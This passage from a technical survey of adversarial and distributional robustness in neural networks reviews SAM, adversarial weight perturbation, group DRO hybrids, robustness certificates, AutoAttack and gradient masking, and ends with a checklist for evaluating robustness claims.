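In the proof, SAM perturbs w by up to r and chooses the w with the highest worst-case accuracy. At this w, accuracy is the same at w − r and w + r. Accuracy falls faster below its peak than above it, so this w is larger than the ordinary solution. Under the theorem, SAM therefore also puts more weight on the strong feature.

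The relative increase in w is r²/(3n), much smaller than Zhang and colleagues' published estimate of about 2r²/3. Their derivation drops a factor of 1/(2n) from the exponent of the Gaussian density. For n = 100 and r = 1, restoring that factor lowers the increase from 67% to 0.33%.

The theorem also requires the other coefficients to stay fixed. Accuracy depends only on the ratios between coefficients, so if SAM could train and perturb all of them, it could scale up the ordinary solution until any perturbation of length r was almost harmless, without giving the strong feature more relative weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not carry over directly to networks with several layers, so the evidence for SAM's robustness in deep networks is experimental.

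### How much robustness SAM gives on its own

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked it with AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 128/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, r = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
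| SAM, r = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, δ = 16/255 | – | – | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, δ = 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM made the networks more robust without lowering their accuracy on unaltered images. Against PGD attacks with a max-norm radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius, SAM with r = 0.4 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 37.9% to 56.4%. These tests give little evidence about robustness at the usual radii, where attacks are far stronger.

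Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when accuracy matters more than robustness, but their CIFAR-100 results weaken this advice. Compared with SGD, adversarial training at the very small radius of 16/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by only 2.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by 46.5 points. It is a better choice than SAM for anyone who can accept that loss and the extra computation.

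The size of SAM's gain is uncertain. Under AutoAttack it was 11.9 points for the ResNet18 with r = 0.1, but 2.4 for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for DeiT, a vision transformer. For r = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. In a text experiment on film reviews, SAM lowered one word-replacement attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%. Overconfidence alone can produce such gains, as in the earlier text experiments, so these gains need to be retested with rescaled scores.

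### Why a flat loss can still hide adversarial examples

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, prove that flatness gives some protection close to each example. They measure sharpness in the network's final layer. With cross-entropy loss, it is the product of three quantities:

(squared size of the final-layer parameters) · (squared size of the features) · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

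where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. Their bound on the rise in loss increases with this sharpness and with the most that the earlier layers can stretch a change in the input. A flat final layer therefore guarantees little if the earlier layers amplify small changes.

Confidence brings the last factor close to zero even when the network is wrong, as with the language models in the previous section. Walter and colleagues attacked a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and measured sharpness after each step. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high, as the attack reached a flat region where the network was confidently wrong.

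They also made a trained network flatter by multiplying its final-layer parameters by up to 50. The loss then stayed almost constant for longer along a weak attack before it rose sharply. But this scaling multiplies all the class scores by the same number, which does not change which class scores highest, so this kind of flattening cannot prevent any misclassifications.

Larger scores alone probably do not explain SAM's gains, because one of the attacks in AutoAttack uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The local guarantee is consistent with gains at small radii but does not imply robustness at larger ones.

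### Perturbing both

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, applies SAM's idea to the adversarial loss:

minimise over θ the maximum over v of the average, over examples, of the maximum over uᵢ of ℓ(θ + v; xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ)

Each input has its own perturbation uᵢ, while the whole batch shares v. In each layer, v may be at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's parameters, typically 0.5% or 1%. As in ASAM, the SAM variant with relative perturbations, this keeps the method from depending on how the layers are scaled. A training step works as follows:

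1. Attack the inputs with ten steps of PGD.
2. Take one gradient step in the parameters that raises the loss on the attacked inputs.
3. Compute the gradient at the perturbed parameters, then apply the update to the original ones.

The method adds only about 8% to training time, because ten-step adversarial training already computes about eleven gradients per update.

Wu and colleagues wanted to reduce robust overfitting. After 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 had 84% accuracy on attacked training images but 43% on attacked test images. After the best epoch, the loss also became sharper with respect to the parameters. The table gives accuracy for the same architecture under 20-step PGD, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the max norm.

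| Data set | Adversarial training, best epoch → last | With parameter perturbation, best epoch → last |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.4 → 44.5% | 59.1 → 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2 → 20.8% | 30.7 → 30.3% |

The method raised the best accuracy and prevented most of the later decline. Random parameter perturbations did not help. Small ones barely changed the loss, and ones large enough to flatten it made the network hard to train.

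The gains were smaller but still clear with larger networks, which Wu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.1 → 85.6% | 52.6 → 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7 → 85.4% | 53.1 → 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2 → 84.4% | 51.1 → 54.2% |
| RST (extra unlabelled images) | 89.7 → 88.3% | 59.5 → 60.1% |

The gain was smallest for RST, where the extra images may already have limited overfitting. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues at the smaller attack radius, parameter perturbation raised robustness from 84.8% to 86.3% for Euclidean adversarial training and from 79.5% to 80.1% for max-norm training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by 0.5 points for Euclidean training and fell by 2.5 points for max-norm training.

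In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) also found that flatter adversarial losses correlated with better robustness on new images. The correlation held for both average and worst-case parameter changes, using flatness measures that do not depend on how the network's weights are scaled. However, flatness alone does not ensure robustness. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest test robustness, because the network had not learned to resist attacks well enough on the training images.

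### SAM under distribution shift

SAM's objective contains only the training distribution, so whether it helps on a different one is an empirical question. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) trained networks on one distribution and tested them on another without further training.

| Shift | Adam | SAM | Best of eight SAM versions |
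|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% |
| Digits with all pixel values raised by 1 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Forest type, sites farther from water | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| School portraits from later years | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

SAM gained 3.4 points on average, mostly from the shift in pixel values. The paper's figure of 4.76% is the average relative improvement. Part of the gain may come from the learning rate, which was 0.01 for the SAM runs and 0.001 for the Adam runs. The last column is also biased upward, because it reports whichever version had the best test result on each data set. Schapiro and Zhao derive a bound for a related setting, in which the network adapts through a series of intermediate distributions. Their bound is asymptotically no better than the existing one for training without SAM.

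Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from plain SAM on images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Plain SAM scored 32.6%, SGD 34.9% and ASAM 36.7%, while adversarial training reached at most 23.1%. One adversarially trained network classified 84.5% of unaltered images correctly but only 16.1% after a change in brightness. That is close to guessing and may point to a fault in the evaluation, so these figures need replication.

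Averaging gradients can also hide sharpness in parts of the data. If raising a parameter increases the loss on one source of data and lowers it on another, the changes can cancel, so the average may look flat while both sources are sharp. *DGSAM* (2025) finds that reducing overall sharpness does not always reduce sharpness in each source, and builds its perturbation from the sources' separate gradients. *FairSAM* (2025) reports that SAM's gains on corrupted images can be uneven across demographic groups. Large groups dominate the average gradient, so FairSAM gives every group the same total weight and favours the sharpest examples within each group.

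### Joining SAM with worst-group training

Group DRO protects small groups, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it needs strong regularisation when a network can fit every group. Perturbing the parameters can help because it raises the near-zero losses, and raises them more for groups whose loss is sharper.

*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (Kim, Lim and Song, 2022) combines parameter perturbation with group reweighting in a method called ASGDRO. Each step computes an ASAM perturbation from the average loss, measures every group's loss at the perturbed parameters, and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. It then updates the original parameters with the weighted gradient. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

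| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% | 67.9% |
| ASAM | 72.4% | 43.3% | 61.6% | 68.6% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| ASGDRO | 91.0% | 90.0% | 71.4% | 79.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from reweighting the groups. ASAM alone did worse than ordinary training on CelebA, and adding it to group DRO improved results by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Kim and colleagues took the results for ordinary training and group DRO from earlier papers, so differences in tuning could explain some of that gain.

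Curvature measurements on Waterbirds help explain why ASAM falls short. The largest curvature for the minority groups was 4,894 after ordinary training and 5,475 after ASAM, but only 447 after group DRO and 342 after ASGDRO. The two methods that train on the worst group made the loss flatter for the minority groups than ASAM did, even though ASAM is designed to find flat minima.

Kim and colleagues also built a digit data set in which both colour and shape identify the class. When they removed colour at test time, accuracy was 61.4% for group DRO and 69.2% for ASGDRO. They conclude that flat solutions use more of the available features, though ASGDRO's accuracy varied by about six points between runs.

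*Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (Huang et al., 2023) introduces SharpDRO, a similar method for images with corruptions of varying severity. SharpDRO clearly outperformed SAM on the most severe corruptions in about the same training time. Its objective adds a sharpness term to the worst group's loss, and *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (2024) points out that this simplifies to the worst group's loss at the perturbed parameters. The objective is therefore close to ASGDRO's, except that SharpDRO concentrates on sharpness in the worst-case data, while ASGDRO computes its perturbation from the average loss.

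Reweighting individual examples adds less. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, it raised SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.31% to 97.41%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

### Choosing a perturbation

If attackers can alter the inputs, adversarial training is the right starting point, and perturbing the parameters as well adds little computation. If nobody is attacking the model and ordinary accuracy matters most, SAM is worth trying, but its benefit under a particular distribution shift needs testing. If the main concern is a known group with high loss, group DRO should come first and SAM second.

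| Method | What it perturbs | Shift it answers | Extra cost | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ten PGD steps | Each input | Small input changes of the kind used in training | About 11 times ordinary training | Much larger or different changes; a new mix of groups |
| SAM | Parameters, shared by the batch | Small parameter changes; some natural shifts | About twice ordinary training | Input attacks at the usual radii; high loss in small groups |
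| Adversarial weight perturbation | Inputs and parameters | The same as adversarial training, with less robust overfitting | About 8% more than adversarial training | The same as adversarial training |
| SAM with group DRO | Parameters and group weights | A new mix of known groups | About twice ordinary training | Input attacks; groups missing from the training data |

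## Testing the trained network

A tester can measure a network's ordinary accuracy directly, but can usually only bound its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation. Every successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed attack can do more than a stated amount of damage, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy or an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

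For one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard, the upper and lower limits on robust accuracy are close. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm radius of 8/255, the network withstands AutoAttack on 32.64% of the test images and is proven robust on 32.24%. But it classifies only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly. The leading networks do far better on both unaltered and attacked images, but the leaderboard lists no proof of robustness for them.

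### The duality certificate

By duality, any penalty γ gives an upper bound on the robust risk. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for the population. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

worst-case population loss at budget b ≤ γb + average surrogate on the training data + sampling term

for every θ, b and γ at once. Take the earlier example with loss z²/2, a data point at 1, half the squared distance as the cost, and γ = 2. The surrogate is 1, so without the sampling term the certificate is 2b + 1.

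| Budget b | Radius δ | Certificate | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |

The certificate is a straight line in the budget b that touches the concave robust-risk curve only at b = 0.5, the budget implied by a penalty of 2. A trained network's certificate is likewise tight only at the budget implied by the training penalty.

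The tester can get a tighter bound at other budgets by changing the penalty γ. In the example, γ = 3 gives a bound of 1.125 at the smallest budget, and γ = 1.5 gives 4.5 at the largest. But larger budgets need a lower γ, which makes the inner search less reliable.

A certificate is invalid if the search used to compute it misses the maximum. In the earlier example with the loss max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −x − 0.5), a data point at 0.1 and γ = 2, gradient ascent stops at the lower peak of 0.35, which gives a bound of 1.35 at b = 0.5. The same budget lets the adversary move the point to −0.9, where the loss is 2, so the bound is false. A weak attack is less serious when measuring robust accuracy, because it still gives a valid, though loose, upper bound.

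On synthetic data and MNIST, Sinha and colleagues found that their certificate stayed above the measured worst-case loss and almost equalled it near the budget reached in training. The MNIST result is weaker evidence because the inner problem was not strongly concave for every training example. The certificate and the measured worst-case loss also relied on the same kind of search, so comparing them could not reveal a peak that both searches missed.

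Sinha and colleagues also left the sampling term out of these plots. For a network with d parameters and n training examples, this term grows like √(d/n), which is about 15 for 11 million parameters and 50,000 examples. By comparison, guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.30. They acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses and suggest computing the certificate on the test examples instead. This removes the sampling term but covers only perturbations of those examples.

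A standard argument extends this test-set certificate to the population. If the tester fixes θ and γ before looking at 10,000 fresh test examples, and the loss lies between 0 and B, then adding 0.012B to the certificate gives a population bound with 95% confidence. The number of parameters no longer matters, because the tester did not use these examples to choose the network.

### Averages and single inputs

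The duality certificate bounds an average loss, so it does not guarantee a low loss on any single input. If the average worst-case loss on 10,000 images is at most 0.1, one image could still have a loss of 1,000. An order-2 adversary with radius δ could move one image by 100δ if it left the others unchanged.

A low average loss limits the number of errors. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average is at most 0.1, the error rate is therefore at most about 14%, but this bound cannot be used to identify the images at risk.

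A guarantee for one image has to cover every point near it. If the right class scores at least 2 higher than every other class, and none of these margins can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, then no change to the image smaller than 0.2 can alter the network's answer. Other methods use exact solvers, analyse simplified versions of the network, or add random noise to the input and certify the resulting classifier. The share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least δ is a lower bound on pointwise robust accuracy.

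Certified radii also give a distributional guarantee. In an earlier example, four images lay 0.06, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.4 from the nearest error, and an order-2 adversary with δ = 0.1 lowered accuracy to 31%. If those four distances are certified radii, the true distances are at least as large, so this adversary cannot lower accuracy below 31%.

### Fast bounds on accuracy

In their 2023 study, Bai and colleagues estimate robust accuracy from the loss, without a long attack. Let V be the average loss, W the average loss on misclassified images, and V_δ the worst-case average loss at radius δ. Their bound is

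robust accuracy / ordinary accuracy ≥ (W − V_δ)/(W − V)

The formula rests on the idea that an attack raises the average loss mainly by turning correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 2.2 on the rest. Then the overall average, V, is 0.4. If an attack can raise the average to 0.6, and each new error adds about 2, at most 10% of the images can become errors, so at least 80% stay correct. The formula gives the same result, 0.9 × 1.6/1.8 = 0.8.

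Bai and colleagues approximate V_δ in two ways, with the first-order formula and with the loss after a single attack step, and use whichever gives the lower accuracy as the lower bound. Accuracy after the same attack step is the upper bound. Computing both bounds for a batch of 100 images took 0.55 seconds on WideResNet-28-10, while AutoAttack took 401 seconds. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, the times were 1.46 and 2,369 seconds.

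Like the first-order formula, the theorem is asymptotic and requires a loss with a bounded slope. It also assumes that under every allowed attack the network classifies some images correctly and others incorrectly, and that attacks barely change the distribution of images within the correctly classified set and within the misclassified set. As stated, this last condition is very strict, because moving every image by δ/2 would violate it even if no prediction changed.

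The results are better treated as estimates than as guarantees. At a max-norm radius of 8/255, the supposed lower bound exceeded the measured accuracy for some RobustBench networks, which a valid lower bound cannot do. The estimates were more reliable at smaller radii, where they could help a developer compare many networks before running a full attack.

### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives a true upper bound that can be much tighter than one based on the steepest slope. It uses a growth curve, which gives the largest rise in loss from moving any training example by at most t. For an order-1 ball of radius δ, the certificate is the height at δ of the lowest concave curve on or above the growth curve. For order p, the same construction puts tᵖ on the horizontal axis and takes the height at δᵖ.

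The bound holds however the adversary divides its budget, because the curve is concave. If the adversary moves half the examples by 2δ and leaves the rest in place, the average rise in loss is at most the average of the curve's heights at 0 and 2δ, which cannot exceed its height at δ.

Suppose the loss rises by at most 10 per unit of distance and at most 1 in total. At δ = 0.5, the steepest slope bounds the rise at 5, while the concave certificate bounds it at 1. The method also works for classification error, whose growth curve jumps from 0 to 1 at m, the smallest distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary. The lowest concave curve above this one rises in a straight line up to m, so the order-1 bound is the training error plus δ/m. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that this formula is exact for small radii.

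At larger radii, the bound can be very pessimistic because it treats every example like the most vulnerable one. Suppose a classifier labels 100 points correctly, with one point 0.5 from the boundary and the others 5 away. With an order-1 radius of 0.1, the true worst-case error is 2.9%, but the bound is 20%.

Computing the growth curve exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu bounds it layer by layer. If the input to a tanh layer moves by t in the max norm, the output moves by at most 2 · tanh(t/2). If a linear layer before it stretches distances by a factor of up to 10, the bound becomes 2 · tanh(5t). At t = 0.5 this is 1.97, compared with 5 from the slopes alone, but at t = 0.01 the two bounds are almost equal. Rectified linear units do not level off, so for a network of linear layers and such units, trained with cross-entropy, the layer-by-layer bound is no tighter than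 the one from multiplying the layers' steepest slopes.

Chu tested the layer-wise bound on a network with two layers of 16 neurons that predicted travel times in Madrid. The layer-wise bound was tighter than the slope bound at radii up to 0.001. The first-order estimate could be above or below the true risk. A second experiment used MNIST but measured the gap between training and test accuracy, so it does not show whether the layer-wise bound is tight enough for image classifiers at the usual attack radii.

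### AutoAttack and gradient masking

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. The first three are white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients. Two of these are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio, and the third looks for the nearest misclassified input. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that changes random square patches and uses only the network's outputs. AutoAttack's standard settings make results comparable between papers.

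The main threat to such tests is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the inputs that cause errors. For example, if a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then cannot leave the original image, although a slightly larger change might cause an error.

RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence, and lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has found. The accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All defence fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when testers added 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of PGD. The accuracy of a network with a differential-equation layer fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked the network it was based on and tested it on the resulting images.

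MeanSparse shows how easily masking can look like progress. It removes small deviations of a trained network's internal features from their averages. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that a significant gain on a ResNet-18 survived the paper's own adaptive attack. RobustBench lists results from a different adaptive attack, which replaces the new operation's unhelpful gradient with a smoother approximation. The table gives accuracy at 8/255.

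| Base network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to help under AutoAttack but was worse than the original network under the adaptive attack.

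Several results suggest that gradients are misleading an attack:

- A single-step attack finds more errors than PGD does.
- A black-box or transferred attack succeeds on images that resisted white-box attacks, even though the white-box attacker has more information.
- Accuracy changes a lot when the tester adds restarts or random starting points.
- Accuracy stays high at a huge radius. With δ = 0.5 in the max norm, an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, so on ten equally common classes no network can really exceed 10%.

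*Auto-ART* (2026) presents an automated tool that screens networks for gradient masking before the main evaluation. Among other checks, it compares white-box and black-box results and flags large differences. Passing these checks does not prove that the attack found every error.

### Current records and their limits

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a 2024 network that classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The original network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, the leading network reached 42.67% under AutoAttack and 75.22% on unaltered images. A newer attack lowered its robust accuracy to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

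Such small changes suggest that AutoAttack's estimates are close to the truth for standard networks without unusual operations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also tested leading networks with BETA, Robey and colleagues' attack that searches separately for each wrong class, and obtained results that matched AutoAttack's. But these tests are all pointwise, so they do not measure robustness to a shared budget, under which Bai and colleagues found much lower accuracy.

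The record CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images and studied what further scaling could achieve. To do so, they trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images of varying quality, then fitted a formula of the form

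loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants B and E depend on image quality. Even with unlimited size and perfect synthetic images, the fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes the same basic architecture and training method, so a better method could change it.

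The test itself may impose a similar limit. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack is also about 90%. In roughly 10% of cases, the perturbed image no longer fitted its original label. A network that kept the original labels for these images would score higher but disagree with people. The usual ground cost in distributionally robust optimisation keeps labels fixed, so it is wrong for some images even at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should produce only images that still match their labels.

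Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, which papers often don't report. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last column of the table includes only robust networks for which a result was available from an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Networks | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, AutoAttack | Change in ordinary accuracy, same architecture |
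|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of robust training, because the training recipes and amounts of data also differ. Many robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra images, so robust training may reduce accuracy by more than the comparisons show.

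### Groups and natural shifts

Robustness to small perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to ordinary changes in the data. Raising every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 brightens it only slightly, but the change is three times the usual max-norm radius and eleven times the usual Euclidean one. RobustBench therefore has a separate test, CIFAR-10-C, for common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. MultiRobustBench covers nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, including distortions of shape and colour, and ranks networks by both average and worst-case performance.

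The most direct test for shifts between places or periods is to keep whole hospitals, regions or years out of training and model selection, then report the results for each one separately, because an average can hide a serious failure at one site. A well-tuned ordinary network should be tested on the same data, since a drop in accuracy may only mean that the new data are harder.

Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably requires enough test examples in every group. For a group with 50 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4.2 percentage points. Across ten such groups, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 83% on average, so the group that appears worst may differ from the others only by chance. Larger test groups reduce this error, and confidence intervals show how much remains.

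### A checklist for claims of distributional robustness

1. **Identify the set.** The claim should state what may change, how the method measures the change, and the order and radius of the ball.
2. **Separate averages from individual guarantees.** If the application needs protection for each input, a bound on the average loss is not enough.
3. **Separate proof from attack.** For a certificate, check that the inner search reached the global maximum on every example and that the bound includes sampling error. Then check that it is low enough to be useful.
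4. **Match the attack to the set.** AutoAttack suits pointwise claims. A finite-order claim also needs an attack that shares its budget between images and does not spend it on images that are already wrong.
5. **Try to break the defence.** Use more steps, restarts, black-box attacks and, for any unusual operation, an adaptive attack. Use the lowest accuracy found.
6. **Check the baseline.** Compare with ordinary training and pointwise adversarial training, using the same architecture, data and computation. Look at accuracy on unaltered inputs too.
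7. **Test the expected shift.** Use separate data from new sites or periods, report every important group, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
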